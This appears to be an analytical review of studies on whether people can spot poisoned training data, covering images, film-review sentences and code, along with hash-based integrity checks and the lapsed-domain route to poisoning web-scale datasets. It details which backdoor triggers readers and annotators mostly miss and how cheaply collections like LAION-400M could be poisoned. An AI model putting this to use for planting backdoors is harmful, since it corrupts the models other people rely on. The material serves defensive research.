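| Label only | 1 | 3 | 91.67% | 8.33% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 30 | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Picture only | 5 | 15 | under 14% | over 86% |

The label-only result comes from three people. Each judged 100 wrongly labelled pictures, so 91.67% corresponds to 275 correct judgements out of 300, and one careless annotator could have moved it by several points. Annotators may also catch fewer wrong labels when an attacker chooses them deliberately. Zeng and colleagues tested only random wrong labels, on the grounds that people judge one picture at a time and would find deliberately chosen ones equally hard to spot. That seems doubtful, because they relabelled cats as dogs in another part of their work, and a cat labelled "dog" must be easier to miss in a blurry 32-pixel photograph than a ship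 labelled "frog".

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures, or about 82 of the 900 in each dataset. Zeng and colleagues call this surprising. It may have been reasonable to suspect some of those pictures, because photographs this small can be hard to recognise even when unaltered.

### Why missing 86% is close to guessing

Zeng and colleagues describe the feature-only result as almost the same as random guessing, which they say would miss about 90% of the poison because the poison ratio is 10%. But a random guesser's miss rate depends on how many pictures they flag, not on how many are poisoned, so the 90% figure is correct only for someone who flags a tenth of the pictures.

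The annotators' own false-alarm rate, 9.13%, is a better benchmark. Someone who flagged pictures at random at that rate would miss 90.87% of the poisoned ones, while the annotators missed a little over 86%. Altering a picture therefore raised the chance that they would flag it from about 9% to at most 14%. The two benchmarks nearly agree here only because the annotators happened to flag about as many pictures as were poisoned.

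Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.25 for feature-only poisons, compared with 2.6 when both the label and the picture were wrong and 2.7 when only the label was wrong. These values assume that the false-alarm rate for each kind of attack was similar to the study's overall rate of 9.13%.

The annotators' advantage of nearly five points over guessing could be real. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in 1,500 independent judgements of poisoned pictures. But these judgements came from 15 people and five attacks, so they are not independent, and one sharp-eyed annotator or one relatively visible attack could account for most of the gap. The advantage is also of little practical use. An average annotator flagged about 96 pictures in such a dataset, of which about 14 were poisoned, while a random selection of 96 would contain about ten poisoned ones.

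### What remains after the inspection

Suppose a company has 1,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and throws away everything an annotator flags.

| | Picture and label altered | Only the picture altered |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures kept, of 100 | 10.8 | 86 |
| Clean pictures kept, of 900 | 817.8 | 817.8 |
| Total kept | 828.6 | 903.8 |
| Share of kept pictures that are poisoned | 1.3% | 9.5% |

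When the labels are wrong, inspection reduces the poisoned share from 10% to 1.3%, but the remaining poison is still enough to weaken several automatic defences that rely on a clean base set. When only the pictures are altered, the share falls to 9.5%, and the company discards 82 good pictures to remove 14 bad ones.

The same calculation works for other numbers. If p is the poison ratio before inspection, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

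poisoned share after inspection = p·m / [ p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

For someone who guesses, m equals 1 − f, and the formula reduces to p. Guessing makes the dataset smaller but no cleaner.

In a larger, less heavily poisoned dataset of 50,000 pictures, with a poison ratio of 1% and both labels and pictures again altered, 54 of the 500 poisoned pictures would remain. They would make up about 0.12% of the pictures kept, around twelve times the 0.01% that Zeng and colleagues cite as sufficient for some attacks of this kind. The estimate also assumes that annotators stay as alert when only one picture in a hundred is poisoned, which is probably optimistic.

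More annotators would not help much against feature-only poisons. The study used three annotators per dataset but reports their average individual performance. If the company discarded every picture that any of the three had flagged, and their mistakes were independent, it would catch about 36% of the poisoned pictures. It would also lose a quarter of the clean ones, and 8.6% of the remaining pictures would still be poisoned.

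### Why did students see clean-label poisons that annotators missed?

These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, who concluded that people readily detect clean-label poisons with or without a reference. The students in their study flagged 70% to 80% of images from the group of attacks that includes HiddenTrigger, a clean-label attack. The two studies differ in at least six ways that could affect their results.

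| | Students | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Altered share of what they saw | 90% of the pairs shown with originals; unstated for single images | 10% |
| Question | Does this look benign or suspicious? | Is this clean, and does it match its label? |
| Size of CIFAR-10 pictures | Enlarged fourfold | No enlargement mentioned |
| Clean-label attacks | HiddenTrigger and a ramp signal (a gradual change in brightness) | HiddenTrigger, the attack by Turner and colleagues, and three versions of Narcissus |
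| Inspectors | Computer science students | Employees of labelling companies |
| Items per person | 20 | 1,000 |

The choice of attacks probably contributed to the average of 86%. Three of the annotators' five feature-only datasets contained versions of Narcissus, which several members of the same research team had devised. In their instructions for repeating the experiments, Zeng and colleagues call it the stealthiest effective attack they had found. The average therefore depends heavily on one attack that is unusually hard to see.

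But HiddenTrigger appears in both studies, so the two groups can be roughly compared on the same attack. The annotators caught less than 14% on average across five attacks, so their five detection rates add up to less than 70 percentage points, and they caught less than 70% of the HiddenTrigger images even if they caught none from the other four attacks. If they flagged images from those four only as often as clean pictures, they caught at most about a third of the HiddenTrigger images. So the students did better than the annotators on the same attack, and the choice of attacks cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the students' figure covers six datasets and three noise attacks, while the annotators saw HiddenTrigger only on CIFAR-10.

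The changes in the Narcissus images are also not obviously fainter than all of those the students saw. The standard version can change a colour value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, while most of the evasion attacks in the student study had a limit of 8. The students with examples still flagged about half of the images with evasion noise.

The professional annotators were not careless, since they found more than 90% of the random wrong labels. By contrast, the paid workers whom Liu and colleagues tried on Amazon Mechanical Turk could not even tell identical pairs from completely different ones. The annotators' success with wrong labels also counts against severe fatigue, although 1,000 pictures is a much longer task than 20. They may instead have lacked experience with altered pictures, since their ordinary work is to decide what a picture shows. No study has given the same images to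 students and to professional annotators, so the effect of their backgrounds is unknown.

The low share of poisoned images may have made annotators more reluctant to flag anything, which would lower false alarms as well as detection. The annotators did flag fewer clean images, 9.13% compared with 12.46% for students given examples and 23.70% for students given nothing. But the difference is too small to explain the result. Based on their sensitivity, if the students had flagged only 9.13% of clean images, they would still have flagged between 46% and 75% of images from the HiddenTrigger group. The rarity of poisoned images might also have made the annotators less attentive, which the false-alarm rate cannot rule out.

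Given the other results, the most likely explanation is the question the annotators were asked. An annotator who sees a frog labelled "frog" can answer half of it immediately, and may move on without checking the background for speckle. The label-feature datasets offer some indirect support. Their poisoned images had both a wrong label and an alteration, so annotators should have missed fewer of them than of the images with only a wrong label. They missed 8.33% of the latter, and students without the originals missed roughly 30% of backdoor images. If annotators had noticed alterations as often as the students did, and independently of wrong labels, they would have missed only about 2.5% of the images with both. They missed 10.8%, so the alterations seem not to have helped them, as one would expect if they were mainly checking labels.

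This could also have happened because the pictures were too small for people to see the alterations. Liu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 128 pixels across, which presumably made speckles easier to notice by making them four times as wide on the screen. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution to future research, and nobody has shown people the same poisoned pictures at both sizes.

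Higher resolution does not always help. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked radiologists to spot mammograms that software had altered. Two of them saw both a higher-resolution and a lower-resolution set, and both were better at telling altered images from real ones in the lower-resolution set. The software had produced each set separately, and its higher-resolution images were more convincing, so this comparison differs from viewing one image at two magnifications.

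Time may also have mattered. In their instructions for repeating the test, Zeng and colleagues allow half an hour for 1,000 images, or 1.8 seconds each. The students took about 3.3 seconds per image when judging single images with examples. The half-hour is a guideline for other researchers, not a measurement of the annotators, but at that speed a person can do little more than read the label and recognise the object.

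Only two of these explanations, the choice of attacks and the reluctance to flag, can be checked against published numbers, and each accounts for at most part of the gap. The effects of the question, the picture size and the inspectors' training are conjecture. Showing the same pictures to one group with labels and to another without would settle the most important of these conjectures. The experiment would be inexpensive because Zeng and colleagues have published their labelling page and a dataset poisoned with Narcissus.

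### What does knowing the attack add?

The annotators had to look for any kind of poison, whereas the participants in Nguyen and Tran's test knew exactly what sort of alteration to expect. For each attack, the 40 participants judged 50 images, made up of 25 photographs of German traffic signs and an altered copy of each.

People missed 38.6% of the warped signs and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean ones. Nguyen and Tran remark that 38.6% is not far from the 50% that random selection would give. This comparison makes the attack look more successful than it was, because someone who flagged 17.4% of images at random would miss 82.6% of the warped ones, far more than the participants did. Over all 50 images, half of them warped, participants were wrong 28% of the time, while guessing would produce 50% errors.

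The warped images that participants caught most often suggest what they had learned to look for. In one, a circular sign was not entirely round. In another, the right edge of the sign curved slightly. Nguyen and Tran point out that real signs can look like this, although few in the dataset do. Someone who had never heard of the attack would see only a slightly bent sign, but participants had learned from the lesson that the bend mattered.

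We can estimate the value of that lesson by putting the results into the formula for what remains after inspection. If 100 of 1,000 pictures were warped, even inspectors as good as the briefed participants, who knew the attack, would remove only about half of the contamination and leave the dataset 4.9% poisoned. Inspectors as good as the students who had three clean examples and no lesson would leave it 9.4% poisoned.

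This estimate of the lesson's benefit is probably too high. Half of the images in the test were altered, so participants had plenty of practice. The original of every altered sign was also among the other 49 images, so a participant who remembered its straighter edge had a clue that a real inspector would lack. The two groups also saw different pictures.

The study by Zhou and colleagues offers a more direct comparison, because it tested the same radiologists before and after a lesson. The attack was meant to fool a finished diagnostic model, and the images were not training data. Software had added signs of cancer to normal mammograms or removed them from cancerous ones. Five breast-imaging specialists first judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then looked at 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, before judging 440 new images.

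| Years of experience | Altered images caught, before and after | Real images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, then 30% | 94%, then 85% |
| 13 | 51%, then 65% | 65%, then 49% |
| 12 | 35%, then 51% | 100%, then 97% |
| 7 | 71%, then 70% | 94%, then 95% |
| Under 1 | 44%, then 27% | 61%, then 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the lesson showed promise, mainly because two radiologists caught significantly more altered images afterwards. But the one with 13 years of experience also became much worse at recognising real images, by about as much as she improved on altered ones, so she was labelling more images as altered without becoming more accurate overall. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly got better at telling the two apart. On average, the five radiologists caught 46% of altered images before the lesson and 49% after it, while their recognition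 of real images fell from 83% to 78%.

The lesson may have done so little partly because it consisted only of pictures. Nobody told the radiologists what the software tended to get wrong, whereas the traffic-sign participants had the mechanism explained to them. Advice such as "check whether round signs are really round" is probably more useful than a hundred unexplained examples, though no experiment has compared the two.

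Seeing altered images may help people recognise real ones. Earlier in the study, the radiologists had judged 100 mammograms without being told that all were real, and recognised between 53% and 92% of them as real. When the next set included altered images, all five recognised a larger share of the real ones, and one improved from 60% to 94%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing the fakes helped them learn what distinguished real images, although practice could have had the same effect. An inspector of training data has far fewer chances to learn this way, because most of the images are clean and nobody points out the poisoned ones.

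Briefed participants tested on the attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* picked the wrong image out of five 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from random guessing.

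## Can readers spot poisoned text and code?

Readers catch most poisoned text when it contains a phrase that doesn't belong, but miss most of it when the only sign is a tone that real authors also use. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), seven people tried to pick out poisoned film-review sentences. They missed 22% of those with an inserted phrase and 76% of those with a conversational tone. In a test on code, three engineers found every sample with the crudest alterations and almost none with the subtlest.

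### How reading differs from looking at pictures

An attacker who alters a photograph usually leaves the scene recognisable, but a poisoned sentence may share hardly a word with the original. Text therefore has no equivalent of a pixel-by-pixel comparison, since comparing the two versions word by word would show that nearly everything had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Ordinary text also varies so much, from formal film reviews to ones full of slang, that an unusual sentence is only weak evidence of tampering.

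Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish concrete triggers, which are fixed strings such as a particular word or phrase, from meta-triggers, which are properties of the text such as its syntax, its style or the concept it expresses. Someone who knows the trigger can find it with a text search only if it is concrete, because a meta-trigger has no fixed string to search for.

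One sentence in the study by You and Lowd calls a film a "routine, harmless diversion and little else". In one poisoned version, the words "I watch this 3D movie" interrupt the sentence. Another version resembles a tweet, with hashtags at the end. A third reads, "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it." A reader has no obvious reason to object to this version, because plenty of real reviewers write like that.

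Code has to keep working after the attacker changes it, which limits how strange it can look. Some poisoned code also has no trigger to find. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes training examples in which insecure code replaces secure code that does the same job, while the written description stays the same or nearly so. An inspector would have to recognise the security flaw itself, which takes more expertise than a general sense of what code looks like.

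Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthy" to describe poison that is hard to detect, attacks that need little poisoned data, poisoned examples with correct labels, and models that still perform well on clean inputs. So when researchers call a text attack "stealthy", they may not be claiming anything about whether readers can spot it.

### Seven readers and 400 film-review sentences

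You and Lowd recruited seven students, all adult native English speakers, and paid them $18 an hour. The sentences came from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The researchers tested ten attacks, five from earlier work and a subtler variant they derived from each. Each variant keeps only one feature of the original attack's style.

The students first judged whether 220 sentences were positive or negative. They then compared 20 original sentences with ten poisoned versions of each, rating how closely the meaning and style matched. In the last task, they looked for poisoned sentences on pages that each held ten clean sentences and one from each of the ten attacks. Each student saw 200 clean and 200 poisoned sentences in this task, including 20 from each attack, which gave 140 judgements per attack.

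| What the reader could notice | Miss rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same phrase inserted in every sentence | 22.1% | 95.7% |
| Biblical English | 36.4% | 99.6% |
| The same sentence structure every time | 37.9% | 80.6% |
| Old-fashioned wording | 45.0% | 99.7% |
| Tweet style | 54.3% | 95.9% |
| Short, choppy sentences | 64.3% | 99.8% |
| Informal language and internet slang | 64.3% | 97.3% |
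| Emphasis on visuals and 3D | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| Conversational, engaging tone | 76.4% | 83.3% |
| Plain rewording with no particular style | 93.6% | 10.9% |

The success rates are for models trained with a poison ratio of 5%. Plain rewording was the hardest to spot, but it barely worked as an attack, presumably because it gave the model nothing distinctive to learn. The conversational tone was the next hardest to spot and succeeded 83.3% of the time. Attackers can sometimes be subtle without losing much effectiveness, since readers missed the short, choppy sentences nearly two-thirds of the time and that attack almost always worked.

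These miss rates are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, and You and Lowd show the readers' accuracy on clean sentences only as a line on a chart. The plainly reworded sentences were close to ordinary text, so the rate at which readers flagged them, 6.4%, is a rough substitute. If readers flagged clean sentences equally often, their sensitivity (d′) was about 2.3 for the inserted phrase and 0.8 for the conversational tone. That would put them well above guessing even on the subtlest effective attack, although a higher false-alarm rate would shrink that advantage.

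The test was easier than inspecting real training data, where a reader would have no lessons in spotting poison and would see far fewer examples of it. The first two tasks were partly meant to teach the students what poisoned sentences look like, and the students also got a practice page with explanations. Half of the sentences in the final task contained poison, and the inserted phrase appeared once on every page. Even so, the students missed it in 31 of 140 judgements.

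Catching about a quarter of the poison would also do little to stop the attack. At a poison ratio of 5%, 346 of the 6,920 training sentences are poisoned, and readers who missed 76.4% of them would leave about 264. You and Lowd report that their single-feature attacks often succeeded more than 90% of the time at a ratio of 1%, or about 69 sentences.

Checking labels would have helped with some of the older attacks. In the final task, students picked only which sentences stood out, but their answers in the first task show how often the sentiment matched the label. For sentences with a fixed structure, the students' majority verdict on sentiment matched the label only 17.7% of the time, because the rewriting had often destroyed the meaning. An inspector checking labels would probably have caught most of these. For the single-feature attacks, the verdict matched the label 93% to 100% of the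 time, about as often as for clean sentences (92.9%), so checking labels would not have helped. These percentages are based on at most 20 sentences per attack.

### Why text-quality scores disagree with readers

Researchers often measure the stealth of poisoned text with automatic scores instead of asking people. Two of the scores You and Lowd tested, ParaScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), measure how similar a text is to its original. The inserted phrase scored highest of the ten attacks on both, at 0.939 and 0.818, although it was the one readers caught most often. The variant that emphasised visuals scored only 0.898 and 0.560, yet readers missed it 72.1% of the time.

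Like the image-similarity scores, these two improve the closer a sample is to its original, and the inserted phrase leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts the words in a text, without comparing the text to its original. Researchers treat lower perplexity as a sign of more natural text. Adding the stray phrase lowered perplexity by 123 points on average, so by this measure the interrupted sentences were more natural than the originals. A likely reason is that the phrase is ordinary English, while many of the originals are only sentence fragments.

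A good measure of stealth should have a correlation with the miss rate close to 1. The published figures for the ten attacks give a correlation of about −0.1 for ParaScore and about −0.3 for USE. With only ten attacks, the true correlation could be zero for either score, but neither looks useful. The students' ratings of how closely each version matched the style of the original predict the miss rate much better, with a correlation of about 0.8. However, some agreement is to be expected, because the same seven people gave the ratings and looked for the poison.

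Later papers still rely on substitutes for human readers. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) has the language model GPT-4 score how suspicious an instruction looks. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) acknowledges that perplexity doesn't show what a reviewer would see, and prints examples of the poisoned texts. Some read naturally, but others are jumbles of keywords that a reviewer would question.

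A filter's failure to detect poison is also poor evidence that people would miss it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned question-and-answer pairs. Most configurations detected none of the poison, and the best missed more than half. The paper concludes that the pairs resemble ordinary training data, which may well be true, since they contain no broken or harmful text. But the inserted film phrase also did well on automatic scores, yet readers usually caught it.

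### Undergraduates reading code

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, studied models that find code to match a programmer's request. They gave six computer science undergraduates sets of 100 short pieces of code, 25 of them altered. The cruder attack added a few lines that wrote log messages and had no effect on the result. The subtler attack only added a short ending to a function or variable name, as programmers often do.

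The study reports its results as *F1 scores*. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned, with recall, which is another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one test, the readers flagged 21 pieces of code, of which ten were poisoned, so their precision was 48%. There were 25 poisoned pieces in total, so their recall was 40%. This gives an F1 score of 0.43, where a perfect inspector would score 1.

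The six students had no previous knowledge of backdoors. Three learned about backdoors in images and three about backdoors in text, and each group decided its answers by majority vote. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Alteration | Lesson | Found, of 25 | False alarms, of 75 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra lines | Images | 23 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Extra lines | Text | 25 | 1 | 0.98 |
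| Same name ending each time | Images | 8 | 11 | 0.36 |
| Same name ending each time | Text | 10 | 8 | 0.46 |
| Varying name endings | Images | 8 | 13 | 0.35 |
| Varying name endings | Text | 10 | 11 | 0.43 |

Readers showed a modest ability to tell the subtler poisoned code from clean code, although Sun and colleagues conclude that people can hardly do so. The group that had learned about text caught 40% of the code with varying name endings and wrongly flagged about 15% of the clean code. Their F1 of 0.43 is only slightly above the 0.40 they would have scored by flagging all 100 pieces, but someone who flagged 21 pieces at random would score only about 0.23 on average.

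F1 also depends on the poison ratio. If only 5% of the code were poisoned, that group's score would fall from 0.43 to about 0.19 with the same detection and false-alarm rates, because most of its flags would be false alarms. F1 scores from tests with different poison ratios therefore aren't comparable.

The lesson about text backdoors seems to have helped slightly more than the one about images, perhaps because code is more like text. But each group had only three people, so one unusually observant student could account for the difference. The students also agreed little about the subtler code, scoring only about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The majority vote is therefore a poor guide to how well any one of them would have done alone.

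### Engineers and the search function

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used more experienced readers and a lower poison ratio. Three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, inspected 375 code samples for each of three attacks. They had heard about poisoning and backdoors in general but didn't know what the triggers looked like. The published detection rates are consistent with 15 poisoned samples in each set, or 4%.

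| Alteration | Poison found | Flags that were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical block of useless code | 100% | 2.08% | 44 minutes |
| Useless code that varies | 88.89% | 16.06% | 67 minutes |
| Renamed variables, different each time | 4.45% | 96.99% | 126 minutes |

Yang and colleagues define the third column, the "false positive rate", as the share of normal samples that participants wrongly flagged, but its numbers fit the share of flags that were wrong instead. Engineers who flagged 97% of all the clean code would hardly have missed nearly all the poison. For the renamed variables, the figures imply that one engineer flagged 20 samples and another 23, and that each was right about only one. The third engineer found nothing. The first two engineers' false-alarm rates would then be 5% to 6%, about the same as their detection rate of 6.67%, so two hours of careful reading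 was no better than guessing on this attack.

Interviews with the engineers show why the identical blocks were so easy to spot. While skimming the code, one engineer noticed an error-handling statement he had seen before. He then used his editor's search function to find every other copy, so he didn't need to judge each sample separately. Defenders can search text and code this way, but not photographs, which an ordinary search box cannot compare.

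The search was less useful for the varying blocks. A second engineer recognised some as suspicious but had to reread the code to find the others. Because the variables were renamed, the engineers had nothing to search for, and the first engineer ended up flagging code that looked messy. Two of the three said that a lower poison ratio would make the triggers very hard to find. That makes sense even for identical blocks, because a reader who sees a strange statement only once may take it for one programmer's odd habit.

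In *SABER*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three graduate students on written requests for code and found a similar spread. The students caught 100% and 85.7% of the requests poisoned by two older attacks, but only 3.2% of those in which the trigger was a word between asterisks. They presumably saw the asterisks, which weren't hidden, but had little reason to suspect them because people often use asterisks for emphasis. Like the Instagram filter, the asterisks are an obvious change that looks harmless to someone who doesn't know it is a trigger. The study doesn't report how often the students flagged clean requests.

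Both studies report statistically significant differences in reading time, with p-values below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time. Comparing three people's times with another three's can't produce such a p-value, because the minimum for the test they used is 0.05 with so few people. Pooling the times for the two older attacks would lower that minimum only to about 0.012. The gap between 100% and 4% is too large to dismiss, but these panels are too small to give a reliable estimate for programmers in general.

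### Rarer poison and larger panels

All of these reader tests come from teams that designed one of the attacks. The teams chose which older attacks to compare theirs with, and had an interest in showing that their own was harder to spot. The results may still be right, and You and Lowd report that plain rewording escaped readers more often than any of their own variants. But the subtlest attacks have had the least independent testing.

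In a larger panel, detection again depended on how natural the trigger read. For *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 34 students to pick the one triggered input out of five for backdoored adapters (small add-ons to language models). Detection ranged from 97.1% for an out-of-place sentence to below the 20% expected from guessing for triggers based on a topic.

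*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested the effect of a warning. Participants had 15 minutes to read four scripts that define a model's structure, two clean and two backdoored, and choose the ones they preferred. After being warned that there might be a backdoor, they had five more minutes to look for suspicious lines. The researchers consider the panel too small to estimate detection rates. The scripts were model code, which someone inspecting training data would not normally see.

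Poison can be much rarer than it was in these tests. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) presents an attack whose poisoned sentences don't contain the trigger. It mentions an audit by experts but draws no conclusions from it, because the audit was too small and its share of poison was artificially high. According to the paper, a realistic test would ask annotators to clean the full training set of more than 67,000 film-review examples. The main experiments used 50 poisoned sentences, so the annotators would be looking for about one sentence in 1,300.

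## What can the owner of the original dataset check without relying on eyesight?

Anyone who holds a trusted copy of a dataset can have a computer compare it with the current version and find every file that differs, however slightly. The students in the study by Liu and colleagues missed about a quarter of alterations even with the original beside them. At their pace, a person would need 11 hours to check the road authority's 8,612 photographs, which a computer can compare in a few minutes. But the comparison only shows that a file differs from the trusted copy, so its reliability depends on that copy.

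### How a hash exposes an invisible change

The owner can store a *cryptographic hash* of each original file, a short value calculated from the file's contents, and later compare it with the hash of the other version instead of comparing the files directly. A computer stores a photograph as a long row of numbers from 0 to 255, called bytes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, takes the row 64 bytes at a time and mixes each block into a running 32-byte value, which becomes the hash after the last block. Because every block is mixed in, changing a single byte anywhere in the file typically flips about half of the hash's binary digits.

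Dropbox's *Content Hash*, a page for software developers, shows how to hash a 9.7 MB NASA picture of the Milky Way. The method cuts the file into three pieces, calculates the SHA-256 hash of each, then joins the three hashes and hashes the result. If someone changed one byte in the second piece from 120 to 121, the picture might look exactly the same, but the hashes of that piece and of the whole file would be completely different. The hashes of the other two pieces would stay the same, which shows roughly where the change is. An owner can reduce thousands of photographs to one value in the same way, by hashing the list of their hashes.

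Write x for the original file, x′ for the current one and H for the hash function. The owner stores h = H(x) while the file is still trustworthy, and later checks whether

H(x′) = h

Identical files always have the same hash. Different files have about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ (1 in 10⁷⁷) chance of sharing one by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to make them share one on purpose. Comparing hashes therefore never flags an unchanged file and in practice detects every changed one, whether the change is faint noise or a black-and-white square.

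The hashes for the 8,612 photographs take up about 276 kilobytes. Comparing the stored list with a new one also reveals added or removed photographs. The owner should hash the labels too, because relabelling a stop sign as "speed limit" leaves the photograph's hash unchanged. If the contractor was supposed to return the files untouched and twelve don't match, a person has to look at only those twelve to work out why they changed. Someone may just have opened a photograph and saved it again. If nobody can explain a change, it deserves suspicion even when the photograph looks identical to the original.

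The list of hashes also needs protection, because anyone who can replace both a photograph and its entry in the list can hide the change. The owner can sign the list with a secret key, which creates a *digital signature*. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the owner signed the list and that nobody has altered it since.

### Harmless changes

Resizing a photograph changes its hash just as poisoning does. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned web pictures, with a download from the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million of them had the same hash. The researchers found no sign of an attack on this collection, so the changes to the other 1.8 million were presumably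 nearly all harmless.

Discarding every mismatch would remove 62% of the pictures still online. Comparing each mismatched picture with its original instead would take about 2,300 hours at the students' 4.6 seconds per pair. If 330 of the mismatched pictures (0.01% of the collection) were poisoned, that would be only about one in 5,500.

A *perceptual hash* avoids most of these false alarms by giving similar values to pictures that look similar. COYO-700M, a list of 747 million web pictures, includes such hashes. But a check loose enough to accept resized pictures also misses some poison. Liu and colleagues measured how far each of their attacks moved a common perceptual hash, where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.36 for one backdoor attack that adds a faint fixed pattern. If the measure counts differing binary digits, as it usually does, at least 64% of the altered pictures had exactly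 the same hash as their originals. An attacker can also design a picture to fool the hash, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attacks they studied.

An owner who still has the originals can do better by repeating the processing. If the contractor's job was to shrink every photograph, the owner can shrink the originals with the same software and settings, then compare the hashes of the results with those of the contractor's files. This works only if the software produces identical output every time and somebody has recorded what the contractor did. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency wrote with other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, advises organisations to store each permanently resized, cropped or flipped copy as a new entry and to document the change.

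### Poison that was there from the start

A hash records the state of a file at one moment. If the file was already poisoned by then, the hash will keep matching the poisoned version. Similarly, a new photograph that a driver sends to the road authority has no earlier version to compare with, so its hash can reveal only changes made after it arrives.

A dataset as large as Wikipedia could be poisoned this way. Developers usually train on the copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, not on the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when Wikipedia makes the copy stays in it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could get into the copy for 6.5% of English articles, though they expect bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. Everyone who downloaded that copy could verify its hash and still have the poisoned text.

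Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each copy back while editors review it. They estimate that editors would undo 90% of malicious edits if the wait were a day, compared with 50% if it were five minutes. This still depends on people recognising a malicious edit, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could make changes that look valid to a human reviewer.

### Datasets that are only lists of addresses

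LAION-400M, from the German non-profit LAION, is a list of about 408 million web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the organisation downloaded the pictures to measure how well they matched their captions, then discarded them. Anyone who wants to train a model on the collection has to download the pictures again from whoever controls the addresses by then.

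When a domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain lapses, and anyone can register it and take control of the pictures at its addresses. In 2022, 0.71% of LAION-400M's pictures were at lapsed domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of the collection, or about 41,000 pictures, for less than $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without supplying any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

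An attacker who controls a web address can change the picture there but not its caption, which is stored in LAION's list. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection. The resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They note that poison in such a collection doesn't need to be hard to see, because nobody checks the pictures by hand.

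The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. This result is fairly convincing for Conceptual Captions, where they could compare the pictures with the originals, but less so for LAION-400M, because nobody had saved its original files. They used numerical summaries of those pictures instead and found that 183 million had changed across 4.2 million domains, of which they examined only a few thousand.

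After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of the pictures. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Published hashes help only if people check them. Two older collections of face photographs already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection could check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

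LAION's hashes also came late. LAION (2024) explains that it calculated the hashes for LAION-5B, its larger collection, in early 2023, after building it. The check it describes compared the pictures with lists of known illegal images and did not look for poison, although LAION presents the hashes as a guarantee that only "previously checked samples" can enter a training set. A picture that somebody had replaced before early 2023 would pass. The hashes for LAION-400M, which dates from 2021, must also describe a later download, since the original files no longer exist.

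To detect pictures that change while the dataset is being collected, a maintainer has to hash each one when first downloading it, rather than when the list is finished. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

### Guidance and signing since 2025

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners adopts the main recommendations of Carlini and colleagues. It recommends that publishers of such lists attach a hash to every item, and that users discard anything that doesn't match. Publishers should also download the data again periodically and remove or review whatever has changed. For data that an organisation holds itself, the guidance recommends signing the original and having anyone who changes it sign the new version. The record of changes should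 allow additions but no silent edits, and the organisation should verify the database's certificate before every training run and stop if the check fails.

The guidance acknowledges that raw web crawls have no original version to hash. It suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, and advises organisations not to use data they cannot vet properly. It also says publishers should certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains nothing malicious when they release it. A hash can't show this, so publishers would have to recognise poison without an original, which professional annotators mostly failed to do when only the picture was altered.

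In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a voluntary list of what a "software bill of materials" (an ingredients list) for AI should contain. For each dataset, the list includes a hash and a record of where the data came from and how it was collected, processed and labelled. The group describes the hash as covering the dataset file. For a collection like LAION's, that file contains the pictures' web addresses and captions, so its hash would stay the same even if every picture changed. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-5B once offered hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the pictures.

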